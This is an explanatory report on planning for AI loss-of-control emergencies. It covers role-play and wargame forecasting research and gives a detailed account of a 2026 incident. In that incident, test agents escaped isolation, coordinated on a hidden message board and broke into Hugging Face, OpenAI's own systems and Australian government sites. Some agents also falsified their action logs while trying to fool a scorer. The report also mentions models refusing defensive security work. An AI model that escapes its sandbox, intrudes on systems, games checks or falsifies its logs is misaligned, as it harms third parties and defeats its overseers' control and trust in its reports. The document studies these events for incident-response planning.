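Each proposal supplies something the other lacks. Somani and colleagues want a threshold for an emergency response, and the border between deviation and bounded loss of control looks like a candidate. But that border is hard to apply in practice, because nobody can tell on the first day how much damage an incident will do. If an agent changes the order in which a port's cranes unload ships, it might be a nuisance that ends when somebody stops the agent, or the first sign that the agent has copied itself elsewhere.

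Waiting for certainty before responding to an incident would usually be a mistake. Suppose that an emergency response causes a loss of 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100 units if the incident would otherwise have grown into a bounded loss of control. Responding is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such growth is above 1 percent. If one incident in 50 (2 percent) would grow this way, the government should respond every time. However, 49 out of 50 responses would be to false alarms, and after the first ten, officials might become less willing to take part.

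A plan can avoid some of this by making the first step easy to take. It could require the developer to call a named official within an hour if it can't confirm that an agent has stopped, or if it finds a copy of the agent on a computer it doesn't control. An engineer can check both early, without estimating the eventual damage. More disruptive measures, such as disconnecting a data centre, would need more evidence. The officials in RAND's European exercises also wanted governments to agree on such thresholds in advance.

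Stix and colleagues call for emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect, and Somani and colleagues call for drills to go with them. No national plan for AI loss of control that a government has adopted appears in either proposal or in the accounts of the American and Canadian exercises. The closest thing to one in these sources is CISA's playbook, under which a company that has lost control of an agent may choose to tell the government.

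## How well role-play predicts what institutions do

The games described so far are more useful if people playing an institution decide roughly as it would. Forecasting researchers have tested directly whether players do this, though not on AI. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong had people act out real conflicts, mostly under false names, and compared the players' decisions with what had happened.

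### Acting out real conflicts

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reports results for six conflicts. In one, nurses went on strike because management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than the one for intensive care nurses and junior doctors. The role-players, mostly students, each received a single role, such as a union negotiator or a mediator, and read it before reading about the dispute. They put on name badges, usually negotiated for up to an hour, and then matched their group's decision to one on a list. Other participants, and 21 game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, read the same material and picked the outcome they thought most likely, without role-playing.

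933 people produced 158 role-play forecasts. Averaged over the six conflicts, 64 percent of those forecasts matched the real decision. The game theorists were right 37 percent of the time, and people using only their own judgement 28 percent. Picking at random from the lists would have been right 27 percent of the time.

Other researchers suggested that game theorists might do better on different kinds of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had written about: an employee's complaint about her pay grade, a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and a dispute over the water of the Euphrates that brought Iraq and Syria close to war in 1975. The table combines these with five of the earlier conflicts.

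| Method | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play by students | 105 | 62% |
| Game theorists (23 people) | 101 | 31% |
| Unaided judgement by novices | 354 | 31% |
| Random choice from the list | – | 28% |

Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1/2⁸, or about 0.004. Green also used the most common role-play decision in each conflict as a single forecast, which was right in seven of the eight. The exception was a protest by Dutch artists who wanted financial support from their government. The government gave in, but only 29 percent of the groups predicted this. More runs would probably have made the wrong forecast look more certain, although the most common answer was close to the real one.

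Acting out a conflict predicted its outcome better than thinking about the roles did. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to consider how each party would see its situation, and then to predict the decision. Over nine conflicts, the naval students were right 31 percent of the time and the organisational behaviour students 33 percent, when guessing would have given 28 percent. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time. The improvement seems to come from the interaction between players, such as when one makes an offer and another refuses it. That is a reason to prefer games to written scenarios when the outcome depends on bargaining.

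These experiments have several weaknesses. The combined figures exclude the sixth conflict in the first set, about a drug company's board and its customers, because nobody played the customers. That is a fair reason, but it was the only conflict in which the game theorists beat the role-players, by 84 percent to 76. Including it would still leave role-play well ahead, with an average of 63 percent to the game theorists' 37. The game theorists were also a small, self-selected group from the 558 Green first approached, and he found no evidence that they had built formal models. In 2005 he could find no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's, so nearly all of this evidence comes from two collaborators who recommend the method.

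### Why an AI crisis is harder to forecast

Green's players chose from lists of three to six decisions. For six of the eight conflicts, he and Armstrong compiled the list after the conflict had ended. The right answer was always on the list, which nobody can guarantee for a crisis without precedent. If the list contained the real response only half the time, and role-players chose it 62 percent of the time when it did, they would be right in 0.5 × 0.62 = 31 percent of cases, no better than the game theorists.

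The conflicts also had few parties and usually ended in one decision. Armstrong's review of earlier experiments, *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment*, concludes that role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to large changes. In Robot Insurgency, RAND's game about rogue agents, the outcome depends on several governments, the AI companies and the owners of the infected machines, all responding to one another. Errors accumulate over successive responses, as they do over the steps of a long written scenario. If three forecasts are each right 62 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 24 percent of the time (0.62³).

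Students also have a fair idea of what a striking nurse wants and what a strike can achieve. But few people know how a national security council would deal with an AI developer in an emergency, and the council itself may not know. A containment measure may also fail for technical reasons that none of the players understands, so the outcome depends only partly on human decisions.

So the experiments are a good reason to expect that people learn more from acting out a conflict than from thinking about it, but they don't justify applying the 62 percent figure to an AI game.

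### Players, facilitators and stakes

The students did well without being nurses or telephone executives, which suggests that players needn't have held the jobs they play. Expertise didn't help people who made forecasts without playing a role either. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that neither group did much better than guessing. Taking a side does change how people think. In one experiment that Green cites, people who read identical material about a legal dispute gave different estimates of a fair judgement depending on which party's lawyer they were playing.

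Officials work under laws and procedures that outsiders playing them don't know. Organisers can give players the real procedures, and can measure the remaining gap by running the same scenario with groups of officials and groups of outsiders. Only one of RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups consisted entirely of officials, so nobody can tell whether it differed from the others because of its members' jobs or by chance.

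Self-selection is harder to deal with. RAND chose people partly for their interest in AI, and the Intelligence Rising facilitators held five of their games at effective altruism conferences. Assigning roles at random doesn't help, because if everyone in the room is worried about AI, the person playing the president will be too. Organisers could invite an entire office, including people who think the subject is silly, or run separate groups of worried and unworried players, since a result that appears in both is much more convincing.

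A facilitator who decides what follows from each move can steer the game without meaning to. Randomly assigning groups to several facilitators who follow the same script would show how much the facilitator matters. Another option is to fix the events in advance, so that the facilitator has nothing to decide. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame about a US-China crisis near Taiwan, which 214 national security experts played in 48 teams. Whatever a team recommended in the first move, the second began with the same accident, in which an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia. This makes the teams comparable, but their first decision doesn't affect the situation they face in the second move.

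The same wargame's organisers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was, how well its crew was trained, and whether China then tried to escalate. Only China's behaviour had a clear effect on what the experts chose. Few AI exercises have enough runs to detect such an effect. Suppose that 30 percent of groups would shut down a data centre without a reporting law and 60 percent would do so with one. Organisers would need about 40 groups in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. RAND has run enough simulations in total, but has spread them over many scenarios.

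Organisers should write down what they expect before a game, because so much happens in one that they can always find some pattern afterwards. Domingos and Han announced before their experiment on AI races that they would compare two levels of risk, and they found no clear difference in how recklessly people played. The patterns they found, such as people responding to an opponent's last move, came from analyses they had not announced. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the data, distinguishes between the two kinds of result. An unannounced finding may still be true, but it needs a new experiment to test it.

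Players in a game don risk losing their jobs or going to prison. Role-play can sometimes forecast accurately without real stakes, since Green's students had little at stake either. Stakes probably matter more when a decision could ruin the person making it, such as reporting one's own company to the police. To test their effect, organisers could pay some groups according to how well their side does and compare them with unpaid groups, but a cash prize is a poor substitute for the fear of prosecution. Unannounced drills with the people who would make the actual decision come closer to real conditions.

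### Language models as players

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models, AI systems that produce text, mainly because models are fast and cheap. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, simulated HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which players draw a random AI incident and respond to a series of new developments. A game takes a small group of people at least 20 minutes, but took less than a minute on an ordinary graphics chip when one model stood in for the whole group. However, a game with only one player can't show that two departments understand a plan differently.

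Hogan and Brennen also had models lead two invented countries that both claimed a province. They instructed doves to avoid war at all costs and hawks to pursue their aims even if that meant starting a war. In 20 runs of each combination, armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, 4 times when one was a hawk, and 14 times when both were hawks. The results therefore mostly show that the models followed instructions, and Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

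Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the same Taiwan wargame as their experts, simulating 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because "about as often" means only that there was no statistically detectable difference, and 48 human teams are too few to reveal a small one. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the members kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and it made no significant difference whether the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

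Those models are now old, but recent ones also differ from people and from one another. Pham and colleagues used a simple race between two companies. In each round, a company either develops safely and moves one step, or develops unsafely and moves one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. The race ends at an unpredictable time after at least five rounds. The leader wins a prize but may lose everything. The chance of that is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds the leader played unsafely. If the maximum is 60 percent and the leader was unsafe in half the rounds, the chance is 30 percent.

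Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The rates for the seven models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The models' play was also much less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the 340 human sequences they compared. Every sequence by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns. Running one model a thousand times therefore produces much less variety than recruiting a thousand players would.

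A plausible move doesn't prove that the model understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but the team didn't run this test on them.

The choice of language model can also strongly affect the result. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites a comparison in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so ruined them. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), earlier researchers found that rephrasing a crisis prompt, or just running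 it again, also changed what the models decided.

*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating Green's test with models, because it scores simulated institutions against the public record. It collects 1,233 laws, export controls and other policy documents, and one task is to predict whether a policy helps or harms each affected party, such as chipmakers or a foreign government. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model that considered all the parties together scored 0.77. Separate agents that each played one party scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages. Green found that people predicted better when they acted out the roles than when they only thought about them, but here splitting the roles among agents made the predictions worse. The tasks are different, so this doesn't contradict Green, but it means his results can't be used as evidence that role-playing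 models predict well.

The main model in these tests was a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021. Le and colleagues chose it because they tested it on policies from 2024 onwards, which its training data could not have covered. A newer model might reason better, but its training data might include the answers. Green could ask his participants whether they had recognised a conflict and exclude those who identified it, which is much harder to do with a model.

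Le and colleagues also give a clear example of how instructions can steer a role-play. Their agents formed 77 coalitions, none of them between the American and Chinese sides. When agents were instructed to reach across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions did so. A human facilitator who encourages cooperation could have a similar effect, and would be less likely to leave a written record.

Language models are still useful for preparing an exercise. An organiser could run a scenario many times and fix any planned events that make no sense before officials take part. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, similarly treats simulations as a complement to existing tools. The policymakers in the study were dissatisfied with tabletop exercises, which were poor at showing what everyone else would be doing at the same time.

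### Finding gaps and estimating probabilities

A gap in a plan needs to come up in only one run for the organisers to notice it. If 30 percent of groups would get stuck on who may order a shutdown, four runs have a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 percent chance of revealing the problem at least once, and ten runs have a 97 percent chance. The organisers can then check whether the gap is real by reading the law or asking the agency, so the finding no longer depends on who the players were. An option that planners had overlooked also needs to come up only once. After someone suggests building off switches into delivery robots, for example, engineers can judge the idea on its merits.

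Exercises can also show what informed people disagree about. RAND's players were divided over whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, and a government could settle that question before a crisis. A survey would be a cheaper and better way to find out how many officials hold each view.

Fourteen wars in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of war in the game of anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. More runs would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show how often real governments would go to war.

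Green could treat role-play as a forecast because he had real decisions to compare it with. Organisers of AI exercises could build a similar record by having groups act out a pending decision, such as a vote on a bill, and publishing the result before the real one is known. Le and colleagues have started to do this with their models, setting aside 68 dated predictions about pending measures that they plan to score after the current US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

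## OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face shut them out without knowing where they came from. OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards, as testers sometimes do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Most agents ran on a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

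### Six weeks of warnings

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI traces the problem to training in May, when agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal server and some found a way to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert, and the responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

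On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the server. The security team found signs that somebody had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it without the weaknesses they knew about. Tests resumed on July 7. The leaders of this response still did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. In the invented port game, the man who knew the cause and the woman looking for it worked for different organisations. Here the people in those roles all worked for OpenAI, so a law requiring companies to report incidents to the government might not have helped much.

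### Nine days to find the source

By July 8 the agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, dividing up work and giving each other instructions. On Saturday, July 11, they got into Hugging Face. By Monday they had run commands on 41 of its servers and copied some private data, including four collections of code.

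| Date | Who knew what | Who could act, and on what authority |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face detected an intruder but not its source. OpenAI had the agents' records but had not noticed the attack. | Hugging Face could lock out the intruder because it ran the servers. OpenAI could stop its own test at any time. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose. | Law enforcement could investigate Hugging Face's complaint under its ordinary powers. |
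| July 17 | OpenAI knew of the attack only as a customer of Hugging Face. | The two companies could compare evidence if both agreed. |
| July 19 | OpenAI learned that agents had broken into its own network. | OpenAI's responders could stop the test. |
| July 20 | Both companies learned that they were probably investigating the same agents. | OpenAI could shut down the models and cut their connections. |
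| July 21 | The public learned that the agents were OpenAI's. | Congress could ask questions, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. |

RAND's players would have called locking out the agents a no-regret step, because it made sense whoever the attacker was. Hugging Face also asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove the agents from a customer's account they were using as a base. Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, but it didn't know it needed to, and they carried on inside its network until July 19.

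Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with AI of its own. Safeguards that stop a model from helping attackers can also stop it from helping their victims. Senators complained in a letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model because American frontier models refused too much of the work.

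OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, an OpenAI security monitor raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began to shut down ExploitGym about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and created an administrator account.

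On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and said that an OpenAI server's name had come up in its investigation. The companies might have linked the attack to OpenAI sooner if they had compared technical evidence on July 17, though OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw the server's name.

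Hugging Face learned the truth about the attack because the agents also attacked their own developer, OpenAI, which then called Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed nothing or had kept quiet, Hugging Face would have had little to go on beyond the server name.

### Six days inside OpenAI

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In the two organisations' joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

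They could read the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which contained each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before acting. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model themselves and had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for data.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 selected transcripts, which its own later check indicated covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the investigators received a much larger set and could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in it. A report written after the first visit would have left out most of what the agents did. An embedded evaluator has continuing access and would not need a new invitation each time the data turned out to be incomplete.

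Nobody could read so many long transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI first had to remove the filters that made the model refuse work involving cyberattacks. Similar refusals had hampered Hugging Face. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' behaviour look better than it was. They did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

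OpenAI also limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents' conduct between June 26 and July 13. This excluded the warnings in May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them. METR had argued publicly for a broader inquiry. According to The Decoder, METR thought a full investigation should trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

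OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting future investigators affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

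### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of them as one of the other 700.

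Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had found an improper way to produce the expected answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. Hundreds of them worked on ways to fool this check, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

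OpenAI's explanation has a somewhat different emphasis. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the two reports, the company calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack. It also describes the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, so the two accounts are compatible, but the emphasis affects how companies should prevent similar attacks. If the agents attacked mainly to get answers, companies should guard the answers better. If they were stuck on broken tasks and guarding against a check that didn't exist, giving agents an acceptable way to stop would help more, and OpenAI says it is now training its models to report impossible tasks.

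Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Among 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. They thought the group's work would be useful, and they tended to help other agents. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused because the attack was unethical. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did, so the refusals alone did not help Hugging Face.

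The investigators also found that, in about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions. The cases they found were small experiments meant to fool the scorer, not people. Still, the investigators relied on OpenAI's logs to learn what the agents had done, and a more thorough falsification would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI published evidence about the causes of the attack, which the outsiders were not allowed to investigate. It had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, attempts to probe computer systems beyond the task became more frequent, and the training process sometimes rewarded them. This evidence is more believable because publishing it was against OpenAI's interest, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

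OpenAI's description of the models also changed. On July 21, it blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August, it called the second model a research prototype it had never intended to release. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also said Astra, its next major model, was not involved. However, according to the technical report, another model in Astra's family took part in the break-in at OpenAI on July 19. These distinctions could matter legally, because a rule that applies only to models a company plans to release would not cover a prototype.

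### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI says that on July 20 it blocked ExploitGym and initially cut off its research agents' outbound network access. By July 23 it had reported that the main model and related models were shut down, but it found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. It also paused some of its training. The table lists the longer-term changes and OpenAI's account of their progress in August.

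| Change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Run high-risk agents on isolated virtual machines behind two separate network barriers | Required, but OpenAI was still building parts of the system |
| Monitor models' written reasoning | Required for training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Pause the activity if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In use |
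| Shut down a test automatically if nobody answers an alert | In development |
| Specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it | In preparation |
| Train models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Under way |

Most of the evidence that OpenAI made these changes comes from OpenAI itself. The technical report lists several of them under "changes made" but then describes them as work in progress. The outside investigators did not have permission to assess the plan. OpenAI names an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as overseers.

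The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change, because it makes stopping the default. On June 27 the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them continue. Because the alert was real, the new rule would have required them to pause the run if somebody had classed the alert as severe. The rule could also have made a difference on July 19. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they then have another 30 to rule out a false alarm. If both limits had applied to that day's alert, the test would have stopped by 13:03, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

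OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have warned its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors in its review, so an incident that nobody has studied yet would be a harder test.

### Letters from Congress

The first questions from Congress came from members with little power to compel answers. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and criticised its apparent failure to detect the attack as it happened. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for the agents' logs. OpenAI replied on August 31 by pointing to what it had already published, which Casar called insufficient. CyberScoop reported that five Democratic senators also complained to the Trump administration that it was too passive about the attack.

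A more serious inquiry began in September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, was investigating how OpenAI had handled the breach. He gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent separate questions, with answers due on September 24. TechSpot reports that some were about the restrictions on the outside investigators.

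One of Hawley's two main accusations, quoted from his letter in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, was that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Wijk and colleagues said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but both statements could be true. Wijk and colleagues were describing their own report and its seven questions, while CyberScoop says Hawley was complaining about OpenAI's technical report.

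He also called it "reckless" to continue testing after OpenAI had detected problems. OpenAI's own timeline partly supports him, since staff let a run continue on June 27 and restarted tests on July 7. But the company had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents then found new ones. Whether continuing was reckless depends on what the people who approved the restart had heard about the earlier escapes. Internal messages could show this, but OpenAI has little reason to volunteer them. A senator's letter can't compel the company to release them, so Hawley's subcommittee would need a subpoena if OpenAI refused.

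### "Rogue" agents or a badly isolated test

People who largely agree about the events disagree about what to call them. Modal's chief technology officer spoke of a "rogue agent", and many headlines also used the word "rogue". Willison (2026), a software developer who has blogged about the incident, quotes him but files the story under "accidental cyberattacks". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Casar blamed "improper sandboxing", meaning that OpenAI had not properly isolated its tests.

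There are good reasons to call the agents "rogue". Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and they found new ways out after OpenAI had closed the old ones. Transcripts have since shown that one agent reasoned that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized". This contradicts Fortune's July report that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

But the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them. OpenAI had run them without its normal safeguards and given them impossible tasks, in some cases with several days to work on them. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be solved as intended. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. This result is preliminary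 and comes from the company itself, but it suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on conditions OpenAI had chosen.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because software can do something that nobody wanted but that its developer should have expected. But they lead to different conclusions about responsibility. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm and taken precautions. Calling the agents rogue makes the attack sound like a surprise and OpenAI sound like another victim, since the agents also broke into OpenAI's network. Agents can't pay damages, so if only they are blamed, Hugging Face bears its own losses.

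Calling the incident a badly isolated test blames the people who designed, approved and supervised the test. It could also put some of the blame on others, such as the company whose server software contained the flaws. Criminal charges would be difficult in either case, because American law on computer intrusion generally requires someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and nothing in the published reports suggests that anyone at OpenAI did.

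How much OpenAI should have foreseen also depends on the date. Surprise was understandable in mid-May, when an agent first left a message for others. It was less so after the alert of June 27, and much less after July 5, when the security team knew that the agents' shared server was compromised. OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its blog post of the same day, it goes further and says they "should have".

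The choice of words may also influence new laws. Legislators who believe that capable agents go rogue however carefully companies test them may want to restrict the training of such agents, while those who blame poor isolation may prefer security standards and inspections, which would interfere less with research. The evidence from July points to poor isolation, but OpenAI had tested its barriers beforehand, and the agents got through them using flaws that nobody knew about. A standard requiring only the usual barriers would probably not have stopped them.

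## Late disclosure: Medicare and the test breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI called Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the attack there. After the attack, it searched its earlier training and tests for other victims. By mid-August it had found that its agents had also got into Australian government websites in June, but it did not email the government about it until September.

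### What the agent did

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, had a website where anyone could look up statistics on medical spending. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's apology at length, reports that OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Models are trained on questions like this one to find and interpret published information. The model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products.

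The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the United States), it turned to the Medicare site and found that it could send commands to the server through the public search interface without an account or password. It read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

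OpenAI's agents also visited other Australian sites in ways that are harder to classify. They found an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information was meant to be accessible. A model also obtained job logs and configuration data through a public mapping tool at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

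### Ninety-seven days

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's side from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament on November 23 at a senator's request. In Australian time, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public 14 days after that, on September 24.

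OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. After a weekend, the agency's testers confirmed on September 15 that the weakness was real, and the agency took the site offline at 6pm that day.

By then, 88 days had passed since the agent found the weakness. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, and it emailed Services Australia 29 days after finding out. The agency took another five days to read the email, check it and act. If OpenAI had written on August 12 and the agency had responded at the same speed, the site would have gone offline in mid-August.

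The government was also slow to share news of the breach internally. Services Australia rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all heard about the breach on September 19, nine days after the email. A ministerial staffer had suggested briefing the institute the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

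A named contact, like those CISA gained from its 2024 exercise, would have saved most of those nine days, but not the 29 days before OpenAI wrote. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an item on the news aggregator HeadTopics. OpenAI's security team had known for roughly three weeks by then, though Altman may not have.

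The agency shared responsibility with OpenAI for the last two weeks before the announcement. On September 18 the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. This was reasonable, since his team was still going through its logs, but it meant that both parties were now deciding when Australians would find out.

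### Questions in Sydney

A Senate inquiry into AI and data centres had already invited Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports. A separate joint committee on AI, with 12 members from both houses, held the October 6 hearing. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

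The committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon replied that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

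Kwon also agreed that perhaps nobody would have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. This was probably the most important answer of the day, because it means that for those 29 days the agency's only realistic chance was a warning from a company that had no legal duty to give one.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The Australian sites, at least five of them, were therefore a small part of what it had found. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of old records. Kwon said the company knew of no other affected sites in Australia. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases.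 The committee had to rely on the companies' own accounts for both claims.

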